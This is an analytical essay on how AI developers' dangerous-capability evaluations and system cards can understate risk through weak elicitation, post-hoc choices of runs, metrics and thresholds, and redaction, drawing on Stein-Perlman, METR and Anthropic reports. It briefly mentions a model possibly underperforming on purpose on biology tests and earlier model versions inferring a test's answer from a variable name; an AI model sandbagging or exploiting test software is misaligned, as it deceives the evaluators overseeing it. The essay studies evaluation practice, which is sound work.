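The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. But a model that averages 20% might always solve a fifth of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. The formula predicts 96% in four attempts, but Sol solved 68.7%. Readers need both measured figures because they can't reliably calculate one from the other.

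### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why o3 fell short or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro but published only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison.

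Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies elicited too little from their models and gave examples in which more effort, or a different way of counting attempts, produced much higher scores.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, on AI research | 0.21, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51, when METR tested the same model |
| A set of cyber tests | 5%, when Meta tested its model | 100%, when other researchers repeated the tests |
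| Google DeepMind's only AI research test | About 0.15 with one attempt | About 0.72 with several |

Even the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24 when Anthropic tested it. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a companion post, used such evidence to dispute Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 3.7 couldn't do software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic had warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought the company should explain why.

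Stein-Perlman called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that the public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak elicitation can make an enormous difference, but not how often it does. In the Google DeepMind example, the two scores measured different things, so the lower one wasn't necessarily wrong. The higher score is arguably more useful for AI research, though, because researchers can often try several solutions and keep the best.

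The criticism about missing explanations now applies much less to OpenAI. In the Astra card, OpenAI compares biology scores with numerical thresholds, several of them based on human experts' performance. It also admits that thresholds for its newer tests are hard to set, and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In the GPT-6.2 card, it separates the tests it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests informed the decision.

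Developers still don't fully explain how they judge test results. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, and OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold without stating the threshold in the text. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no threshold yet for a simulation of automated laboratory work. Anthropic sets thresholds for individual tests but has no formula for combining them, as its CB-1 decision on Mythos 5.1 showed.

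### Launch settings and danger-test settings

OpenAI's launch announcement and system card for GPT-6 Astra provide enough detail for a direct comparison. According to Mowshowitz's review *GPT-5.6*, the Ultra setting goes a step beyond the Max reasoning setting and lets a model start subagents.

| Setting | Launch announcement | Danger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Best score from any effort level | Ultra in expert-led cyber tests |
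| Attempts | One and four on SRE-Bench | One and four on SRE-Bench, five combined on ExploitBench |
| Limits | No time limit on ExploitGym | No time limit on ExploitGym, but a token limit |
| Tools and scaffolding | Tools for Humanity's Last Exam, extra instructions for one coding test | Web access and up to 64 subagents in expert-led cyber tests |
| Refusals | Cyber tests without production safeguards | Refusals counted as successes in some biology tests, helpful-only versions in others |

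For cyberattacks, the danger tests were at least as demanding as the launch benchmarks, and some results appear in both documents. The footnotes to the launch scores describe nothing on the scale of one expert-led danger test, in which Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a browser through previously unknown flaws. The browser turned out to lack some of its usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas.

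OpenAI's tests of AI research ability look weaker. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has to improve a smaller AI model, and OpenAI gives it five hours instead of the original test's ten. For a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produces a range of strong solutions using software that applies extra computation, then ranks the tested models' solutions against them. The tested models work without this software, so the score measures how they compare with the stronger setup, but not whether Astra could reach a dangerous level by using it.

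This matters because OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model that falls short on a test that elicits too little of its capability may only appear safe, whereas one that crosses the threshold despite the weak test is still dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold two months later, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged the earlier model, since the new one may be more capable.

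The record for Anthropic and Google is more mixed. Readers of Anthropic's September card can at least see which safeguards applied in each test. Anthropic modified two capability benchmarks in the same card, according to footnotes in OpenAI's launch announcement. Such changes may fix faulty questions or make a test easier, but they don't show that Anthropic put less effort into its danger tests.

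Google used Deep Think in its danger tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so low reasoning effort isn't the obvious problem. Refusals might have lowered the scores, since the Future of Life Institute lists no version with refusals reduced. If Gemini refused some of the biology questions and Google counted the refusals as wrong answers, the scores would understate the model's knowledge of biology.

### Product modes with more computation

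Customers can sometimes buy a mode that uses more computation than the version in the danger tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes GPT-5 Thinking Pro as the thinking model with extra parallel computation, but it concentrates on other versions and has further results in an appendix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the Thinking version, and critics complained that GPT-5.4 Pro had no card of its own. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it used the standard model as a proxy for Pro.

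OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra Pro in its more expensive subscriptions. Neither the dangerous capabilities chapter of the Astra card nor the benchmark tables in the launch announcement give separate results for it. This is therefore a gap in testing or disclosure, not a case of OpenAI advertising a Pro score without the matching danger test.

A proxy is adequate if a better result wouldn't change the decision. Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so a higher score from Astra Pro would not have moved it into a higher category. In biology, OpenAI put Astra at High but below Critical, so a stronger mode could change the decision. OpenAI could check this with a single test, by running Astra Pro on the biology test where Astra came closest to the Critical threshold. Astra Pro might even do worse than Astra, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on cyberattack tests with Deep Think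 on.

### Helpful-only models, experts, cost and margins

Developers can reply that they test helpful-only versions, which rarely refuse. The documents support this well for OpenAI and for outside testers. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute turned off the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models, and warns that the results don't represent the public versions.

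Helpful-only models solve only the problem of refusals. They still need enough time, tools and attempts, and they don't always score highest. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35. OpenAI sensibly ran both and reported the higher score. Removing safeguards also doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose, which Mowshowitz worried about when GPT-6.2's scores on some biology tests fell slightly.

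Another reply is that experts can judge a model better than a benchmark can. The browser attack supports this, because it revealed an ability that a fixed set of questions might have missed. An exercise that Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 card gives weaker support. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a model without safeguards, and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" creatively. But OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an attacker without specialized knowledge. OpenAI's Critical threshold is largely about helping experts develop new threats, and the exercise provides little evidence of what an expert could get by pushing harder. OpenAI does describe the exercise as a pilot, and has withheld the details for safety reasons.

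Long runs are expensive because they need computation and expert supervision. The expense explains weak tests, but it doesn't make their results more informative. A developer can run the expensive settings on part of a test and report the difference. OpenAI did something close to this when it removed the time limit on ExploitGym.

Developers may also argue that their models are so far below a threshold that stronger elicitation wouldn't matter. The margins vary across Astra's four current tests for the Critical biology threshold.

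| What the model predicts | Astra's best reported score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well modified virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The virus-shell result is the closest, with a gap of 0.072. That is small compared with some of the differences Stein-Perlman found, although those came from other kinds of test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, almost the same as Astra, which suggests that general model improvements aren't enough to close the gap, but stronger tools or more attempts still might.

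OpenAI calls its biology scores a "conservative upper bound" when it counts refusals as successes. In the same card, it warns that its evaluations are a "lower bound" on what the model could do with better prompts, longer runs or further training. These statements are compatible because the first concerns refusals and the second concerns everything else, so the published score could be too high or too low.

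Even a large margin can come from a badly designed test. On an older biology test, Astra chose among five proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. It scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30%, though guessing would score 20% on average for anyone who knew that only one answer was right. OpenAI hadn't told Astra this, but found that some earlier versions had inferred it from a variable name in the test's software. OpenAI is retiring the test.

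## Choosing runs, metrics and thresholds after seeing results

After running a test, the developer still has to decide which runs count, how to grade half-right answers, which tasks were faulty and what score would be worrying. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to make these decisions after seeing how they affect the result. It is harder to spot than a missing test because the card still reports a real score.

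The best-known demonstration is a psychology paper, *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), in which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. Researchers who fixed their analysis beforehand would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time, but those who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for sex and drop one of three conditions could do so 61% of the time. They also used such freedoms in an experiment on real students, and got the impossible result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people about a year and a half younger.

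Gelman and Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that choosing an analysis after seeing the data can bias a result even when nobody is cheating. A researcher may run only one analysis, in good faith, and still get a biased result if different data would have led them to a different analysis.

Checking results only when they are higher than expected pushes scores down, even if each correction is right. Suppose a team expects its model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 58%. The team reads the transcripts to find out why, discovers that six of the solved tasks revealed their answers, and removes those tasks. If the model had scored 40%, nobody would have read the transcripts, and any faults that lowered the score would have stayed in.

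Deliberate selection means calculating several results and publishing the convenient one. Telling staff to be honest might prevent that, but it wouldn't help the team in this example, which was already honest. That team needs a routine, such as reading the same number of transcripts whatever the score.

### Five runs of one test

The effect of choosing among runs is easy to calculate. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and a model solves each task with probability one half, so that it is exactly at the threshold. The score from a single run has a standard error of

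√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

About two runs in three will therefore score between 45% and 55%. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, that score will average about 44%, or 1.16 standard errors below the true rate.

| Number of runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 71% |
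| 5 | 44% | 95% |
| 10 | 42% | 99.8% |

On average, the highest of the five runs would score about 56%. A developer could report 56% in the launch announcement and 44% in the chapter on dangerous capabilities, and both would be true scores from the same test.

This works only for a model near the threshold. If the true rate were 60%, the lowest of five runs would average about 54%, with only an 8% chance that any run fell below 50%. The calculation also assumes that chance affects the result on every task. A model that always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the others scores 50% every time, so repeated runs would not produce a lower score.

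Other choices add to the effect. In this invented example, each row keeps the choices made in the rows above it.

| Choice | Tasks solved | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one typical run | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Run three similar snapshots five times each and report the lowest score | 41 of 100 | 41% | 50% |
| Exclude five of the solved tasks as faulty | 36 of 95 | 38% | 50% |
| Fail four answers that had minor errors | 32 of 95 | 34% | 50% |
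| Compare the model with the best human experts instead of average ones | 32 of 95 | 34% | 60% |

A model exactly at the threshold now seems to be 26 points below it. The developer could defend most of these choices. The tasks may have been faulty, an exploit with a minor error may not work, and the best experts may be the right comparison if the worry is that a model could replace them. But 15 runs, two task lists, two ways of grading and two human baselines give 120 possible results, and the developer needs to report only one of them in the card.

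A single choice can be enough. Whether GPT-6 Astra reached the threshold on OpenAI's biological weapons test depended on how graders treated refusals.

### Twenty-seven private versions before Llama 4

The best-measured case of reporting the best of many results comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by ordinary usefulness. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores shows how often one should beat the other. For example, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time.

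*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

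To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies was due to chance alone. If the margins are the usual 95% confidence margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high. Real variants also differ in quality, so the best of 27 should gain more than that. It is unclear how much more, because the study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and a gain of about 50 points from twenty in another.

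Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The site's operator, LMArena, disputed the study. It said that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases, so nobody can simply claim the highest score from testing, and that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. LMArena had already revised its rules that April, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human voters, which differed from the version Meta released.

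LMArena's reply is partly right. If a developer picks the best of 27 versions and the site then scores it only on new votes, the part of its lead that came from luck will disappear, leaving a version that visitors do prefer. But a developer with 27 chances to please the voters still has an advantage over one with a single chance. Singh and colleagues found that it also collects more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. They recommended that the site permanently publish the scores of all private versions and limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

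Developers usually run dangerous capability evaluations themselves. Once a developer has chosen a score, nobody else's results come in to correct it, as new votes can correct a score based on voting.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

A developer can also change the threshold without changing the scores. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through several versions in 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in effect by the time the company published its August risk report. According to The Next Web, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

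Anthropic made this change on May 26 and announced it on its policy page, with a marked-up copy. Its stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good argument for the change. "Significantly help" is vague and might include the help a well-stocked library provides. Very few people know how to design a novel weapon. If that scarcity protects everyone else, the developer should ask whether a model removes it.

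The timing is awkward, though, because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview and released Mythos 5 two weeks later. In the August report, it wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That sounds like meeting the old threshold, or at least coming close.

Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. A team that already has the rare experts would still get significant help if a model let it finish in half the time. He also expects any leading developer to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He thinks the resulting decisions have mostly been good so far, but that the bar for changing the rules should be much higher, especially when a specific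 model prompts the change.

Gelman and Loken's point applies here too. The new wording may well be better, and Anthropic may have chosen it for the reason it gave, but we don't know whether the company would have rewritten the threshold if its models had not been close to it.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is now reached when automating research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, the company says it most fears compounding progress, equivalent to multiplying its resources by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. It describes a doubling as "a potential early warning" of that. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

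On this reading, a developer can cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low. METR came close to that conclusion in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said it was less than twofold. METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative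 than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but "less than two" draws attention to a threshold that has not been reached.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It compared how fast a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rose before and after October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the method, according to Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

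| Analysis | Pace of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic card gave about 1.7, and that including the newest internal models raised this to 1.9. The choice of earlier period also affects the result, because Anthropic's fairly slow progress before late 2025 makes later progress look faster.

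The doubling must also result from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, a pace of 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, which is below the threshold. But AI was probably already helping somewhat during METR's comparison period, and Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace before any AI help. If AI had already made research 15% faster by then, the figure becomes 1.72 × 1.15, or 1.98, which is still below the threshold. Someone who assumed 20% instead would get 2.06 and conclude that the threshold had been crossed.

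Informed people disagree. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the evidence to mean that the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's staff did not all agree even on the overall pace. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". News coverage leaves out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's central judgment but omits how far it might be wrong.

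### What replaces a saturated test

The doubling threshold would matter less if a test could directly show whether a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated, so, as ai.rud.is observes, the company is less confident than before in its assessment of the risk from automated research, though it still rates that risk as "low".

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate a research project lasting several weeks. It based this partly on observed mistakes, such as the model focusing on poor measures of success in an open-ended task, and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic.

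In September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for Mythos 5.1, including scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. A set of 212 scores is better than five picked by the developer, but it also gives whoever interprets the scores a lot of room to choose which ones to emphasize. If each score had a 5% chance of being unusually low by luck, about 11 of them would be. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

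Developers can write harder tests, but they also make choices in designing them. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model has to find the root causes of problems that the company's own staff once solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, and considers 85% the score at which a model could fully replace its research staff. Model 2, an unreleased internal model, scored 62.8%.

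Removing easy problems makes improvements easier to see, but it also lowers the scores. If the filter had removed 80 of 200 problems, and Model 2 could solve all 80, it would score about 78% on the full set, compared with 62.8% on the filtered set. Both scores would be accurate, but the gap between 62.8% and 85% means little unless Anthropic chose 85% for the filtered set.

The size of a model's improvement can also depend on the measure. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench but by about 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, a gain that Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. This may be because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to make it good at everything. A developer could present Model 2 as a small step by quoting the index or as a large one by quoting CoBench.

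When tests can no longer establish how much risk a model poses, developers ask their employees. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey about automated research. METR reviewed that section in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

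The choice of question makes a large difference. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voting with emoji estimated that the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about 2 times faster. The two estimates are compatible because an employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week and then wait just as long as before for the computers to run it.

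The novel-weapons decision also depends more on people than on automatic scores. In a review of that decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR lists dependence on human-intensive evaluations among its main points and notes that the latest automated test it knew of dated from May. Human evaluations are expensive to repeat, so a developer will seldom have five runs to average.

Developers can also use their discretion to be more cautious than their formal analysis requires. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior people at the company had disagreed about the change.

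### Reporting every reasonable result

The simplest remedy is to report all the runs. In the five-run example, the 500 attempts together give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a typical report would give a score of 50% with a 95% interval from about 46% to 54%. Readers would see that the model is too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on.

Publishing an interval for only the chosen run would not achieve this. The lowest run, at 44%, has an interval from about 34% to 54%. This includes the true value but is centered too low, so most readers would conclude that the model is probably below the threshold. An interval accounts for chance variation within the chosen data but not for the effect of choosing it, which is why METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the range it got from changing its assumptions.

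A developer could also agree to treat a model as below a threshold only when the whole interval is below it. With a threshold of 50%, that would require a score of 40% or less from a single run, but about 45% would be enough from five runs combined. A developer whose model is safe would then have a good reason to run the test more often and publish every result. One weakness of this rule is that repeating the same 100 tasks doesn't show how the model would do on 100 different ones.

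The equivalent for metrics, task lists and baselines is to show the result under every reasonable combination, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. If there are 120 combinations, a developer could plot the results from lowest to highest and mark the threshold. If all 120 are on the same side of the threshold, the choices don't affect whether the model reached it. If 70 are above and 50 below, the developer shouldn't write in the card that the model "did not reach" the threshold without stating which choices that conclusion depends on.

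It is hard to decide which combinations are reasonable. A developer can leave out the ones it dislikes, or pad the chart with foolish ones that look good. An outside evaluator could draw up the list instead, or the developer could commit to its analysis before running the test. The extra work is smaller than it seems, because most combinations reuse runs the developer already has and need only new grading or arithmetic.

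For surveys, METR recommended that Anthropic use larger samples, finer answer options and better framing. It would also help to publish the exact questions, how many people received them, how many answered and the full distribution of answers. Readers could then see any missing responses and decide what to make of them.

When a developer rewrites a threshold, it could judge its current models under both the old and the new wording for at least one report. Anthropic came fairly close to this in August by disclosing that its models might provide significant uplift. It could have added one sentence saying whether that uplift would have crossed its April threshold.

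## Redaction and when withholding is justified

A developer can publish the result of every run and still keep the test questions secret. For a test on biological weapons, it probably should keep them secret, because detailed questions with correct answers could help someone make such a weapon. Redaction means removing such material and telling the reader that something was removed.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, lists "selective disclosure" as good practice. ISED uses the phrase more narrowly than critics of AI developers do, to mean withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make a test invalid. It wants evaluators to be as open as possible about everything else.

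### Reasons for secrecy

Developers and evaluators give four main reasons for withholding material:

- Details can help attackers. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would be what ISED calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".
- Publication can spoil a test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers may end up in the training data. Later models may then score well without being any more capable.
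- Details can expose security weaknesses, in a developer's own systems as well as in its models.
- Evidence can reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer trained a model and how much computation it used.

The best argument for caution is that developers can release withheld details later but can't take back what they've published. Details that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, so ISED advises evaluators to work out what readers could infer from material before sharing it.

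Trade secrets aren't on ISED's list, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites them alongside misuse as a reason the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. There is also a safety argument for withholding them. Publishing information that would help rivals build more powerful models sooner could speed up a race that Anthropic's chief executive has asked companies to slow down. This argument is serious, but also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead.

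### A method, a score or the existence of a test

Each of these reasons covers less than it may seem to at first.

| Reason | Method and test content | Score | Existence of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Often justifies withholding | Rarely | Almost never |
| Spoiling the test | Yes for questions and answers, no for a general description | No | No |
| Security weaknesses | Yes, until the developer fixes them | Sometimes, until then | Rarely |
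| Trade secrets | Yes for training methods and computation | Sometimes, for unreleased models | Rarely |

ISED says that the reasons for withholding usually concern the design of an evaluation. Its example of a well-reported result is a score of 83 out of 100 questions, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Reporting the result of a secret weapons test this way would teach readers nothing about making a weapon.

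Developers are sometimes justified in withholding a score or the name of a test. An attacker can use scores to choose between models, which matters most when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't add safeguards to those copies later. A very specific test name could also point to a technique that few people have thought of. The developer could still report, for example, that it tested the model on chemical weapons and whether the result was above or below the alarm level.

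Developers can keep a test from leaking into training data without hiding much about it. ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps write a few artificial examples. They can also publish some questions and keep the rest secret as a check. Suppose an evaluator randomly selects 100 of 300 questions to publish, and a later model answers 85% of those correctly but only 60% of the secret ones. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so a 25-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the model has probably trained on the published questions. ISED warns that keeping a small portion secret isn't enough to prevent this problem, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

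Security concerns usually justify withholding evaluation results only temporarily. A developer shouldn't publish a working attack before it has a fix, but those concerns don't justify withholding the attack for long afterward.

Trade secrets give a stronger reason for withholding scores, because results from an unreleased model show competitors how far ahead a company is. But the wording of a safety conclusion seldom reveals how a company built its model. Anthropic's admission, quoted by Brinsa, that AI might plausibly have more than doubled the pace of its research appeared only in the private version of the August report. That sentence wouldn't help a competitor train a better model, but readers judging whether Anthropic had reached its threshold would have wanted it.

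### What a reader learns about a removal

Marking an omission with a black bar is enough to make it a redaction, but it is more useful to also explain what kind of material was removed and whether the conclusion depends on it.

In 2025, after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. According to METR, none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Readers could not check that claim, but they knew what kinds of material had been removed.

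Marked redactions don't show everything a developer kept private. For its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. It also received a separate, unpublished document containing an internal review of the report and some of the evidence behind the report's claims. Readers of the public version could count the five redactions but would have no reason to count the separate document.

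The terms were looser in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what private information it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

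In METR's pilot, a company could leave silently at any point before approving its information, apparently even after reading METR's private findings. Suppose six companies join such a project and two leave because the findings are alarming. The public report would name only the other four, and everything in it about them would be true. The pilot's terms allowed this, though nothing suggests that it happened.

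METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies also removed other details that supported METR's main claims, and METR disclosed that this had happened but did not mark each removal. These unmarked removals fall between redaction and omission, because readers know that material is missing but can't tell where.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both its acceptance of the silent exit option and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator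 and to the public.

| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's power | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Leave silently, or remove its own private information | Individual redactions only if METR thought them highly relevant, plus a general notice about the others |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Block publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and no conclusion changed |
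| Review of Anthropic's automated research section, November | Remove private information | A description of every redaction important to the conclusions |
| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Remove private information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, with a list of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and made minor changes after hearing from the company. METR had much more access for its November assessment, so it saw far more confidential information that Anthropic might want to remove from the report. A heavily redacted report can therefore come from a more thorough investigation than one with no redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's openness.

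### The missing evidence on Anthropic's research

The estimate of about 1.9 times comes from the November assessment, in which METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the investigation lasted 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed staff and saw training metrics, computation by area, scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

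METR writes at the top of the assessment that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that some of these details are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

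Anthropic let METR publish a worrying conclusion and has since said that it broadly agrees with it, so the redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. They do limit how well anyone else can check the conclusion. The public argument relies heavily on a capability index, and outsiders can challenge how METR used it, but they can't check how METR used most of the evidence it found more informative. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish.

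That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so it may not all have pointed to faster progress. The ambiguity also makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, who have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

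Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which covers what might stop research from speeding up further. An outsider trying to work out what happens next would probably want that analysis most. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report couldn't have been released without them. The strongest defense of the arrangement is that a company might never have allowed METR to investigate if it couldn't protect its secrets. This argument is less persuasive for each redaction taken separately, because Anthropic might have allowed the investigation with half as many.

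### Letting some readers see more

Evaluators can share different amounts of detail with different audiences. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organizations, and the model's developer. An outside tester might send the developer a full description of a jailbreak, give a government institute enough to assess the danger, and tell the public only how serious it was.

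Anthropic has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It says that evaluators should share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

A trusted reader is especially useful for checking whether a redacted document gives a fair impression of the full one, because people who see only the public version cannot compare the two. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It covered the redactions in its review and judged that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

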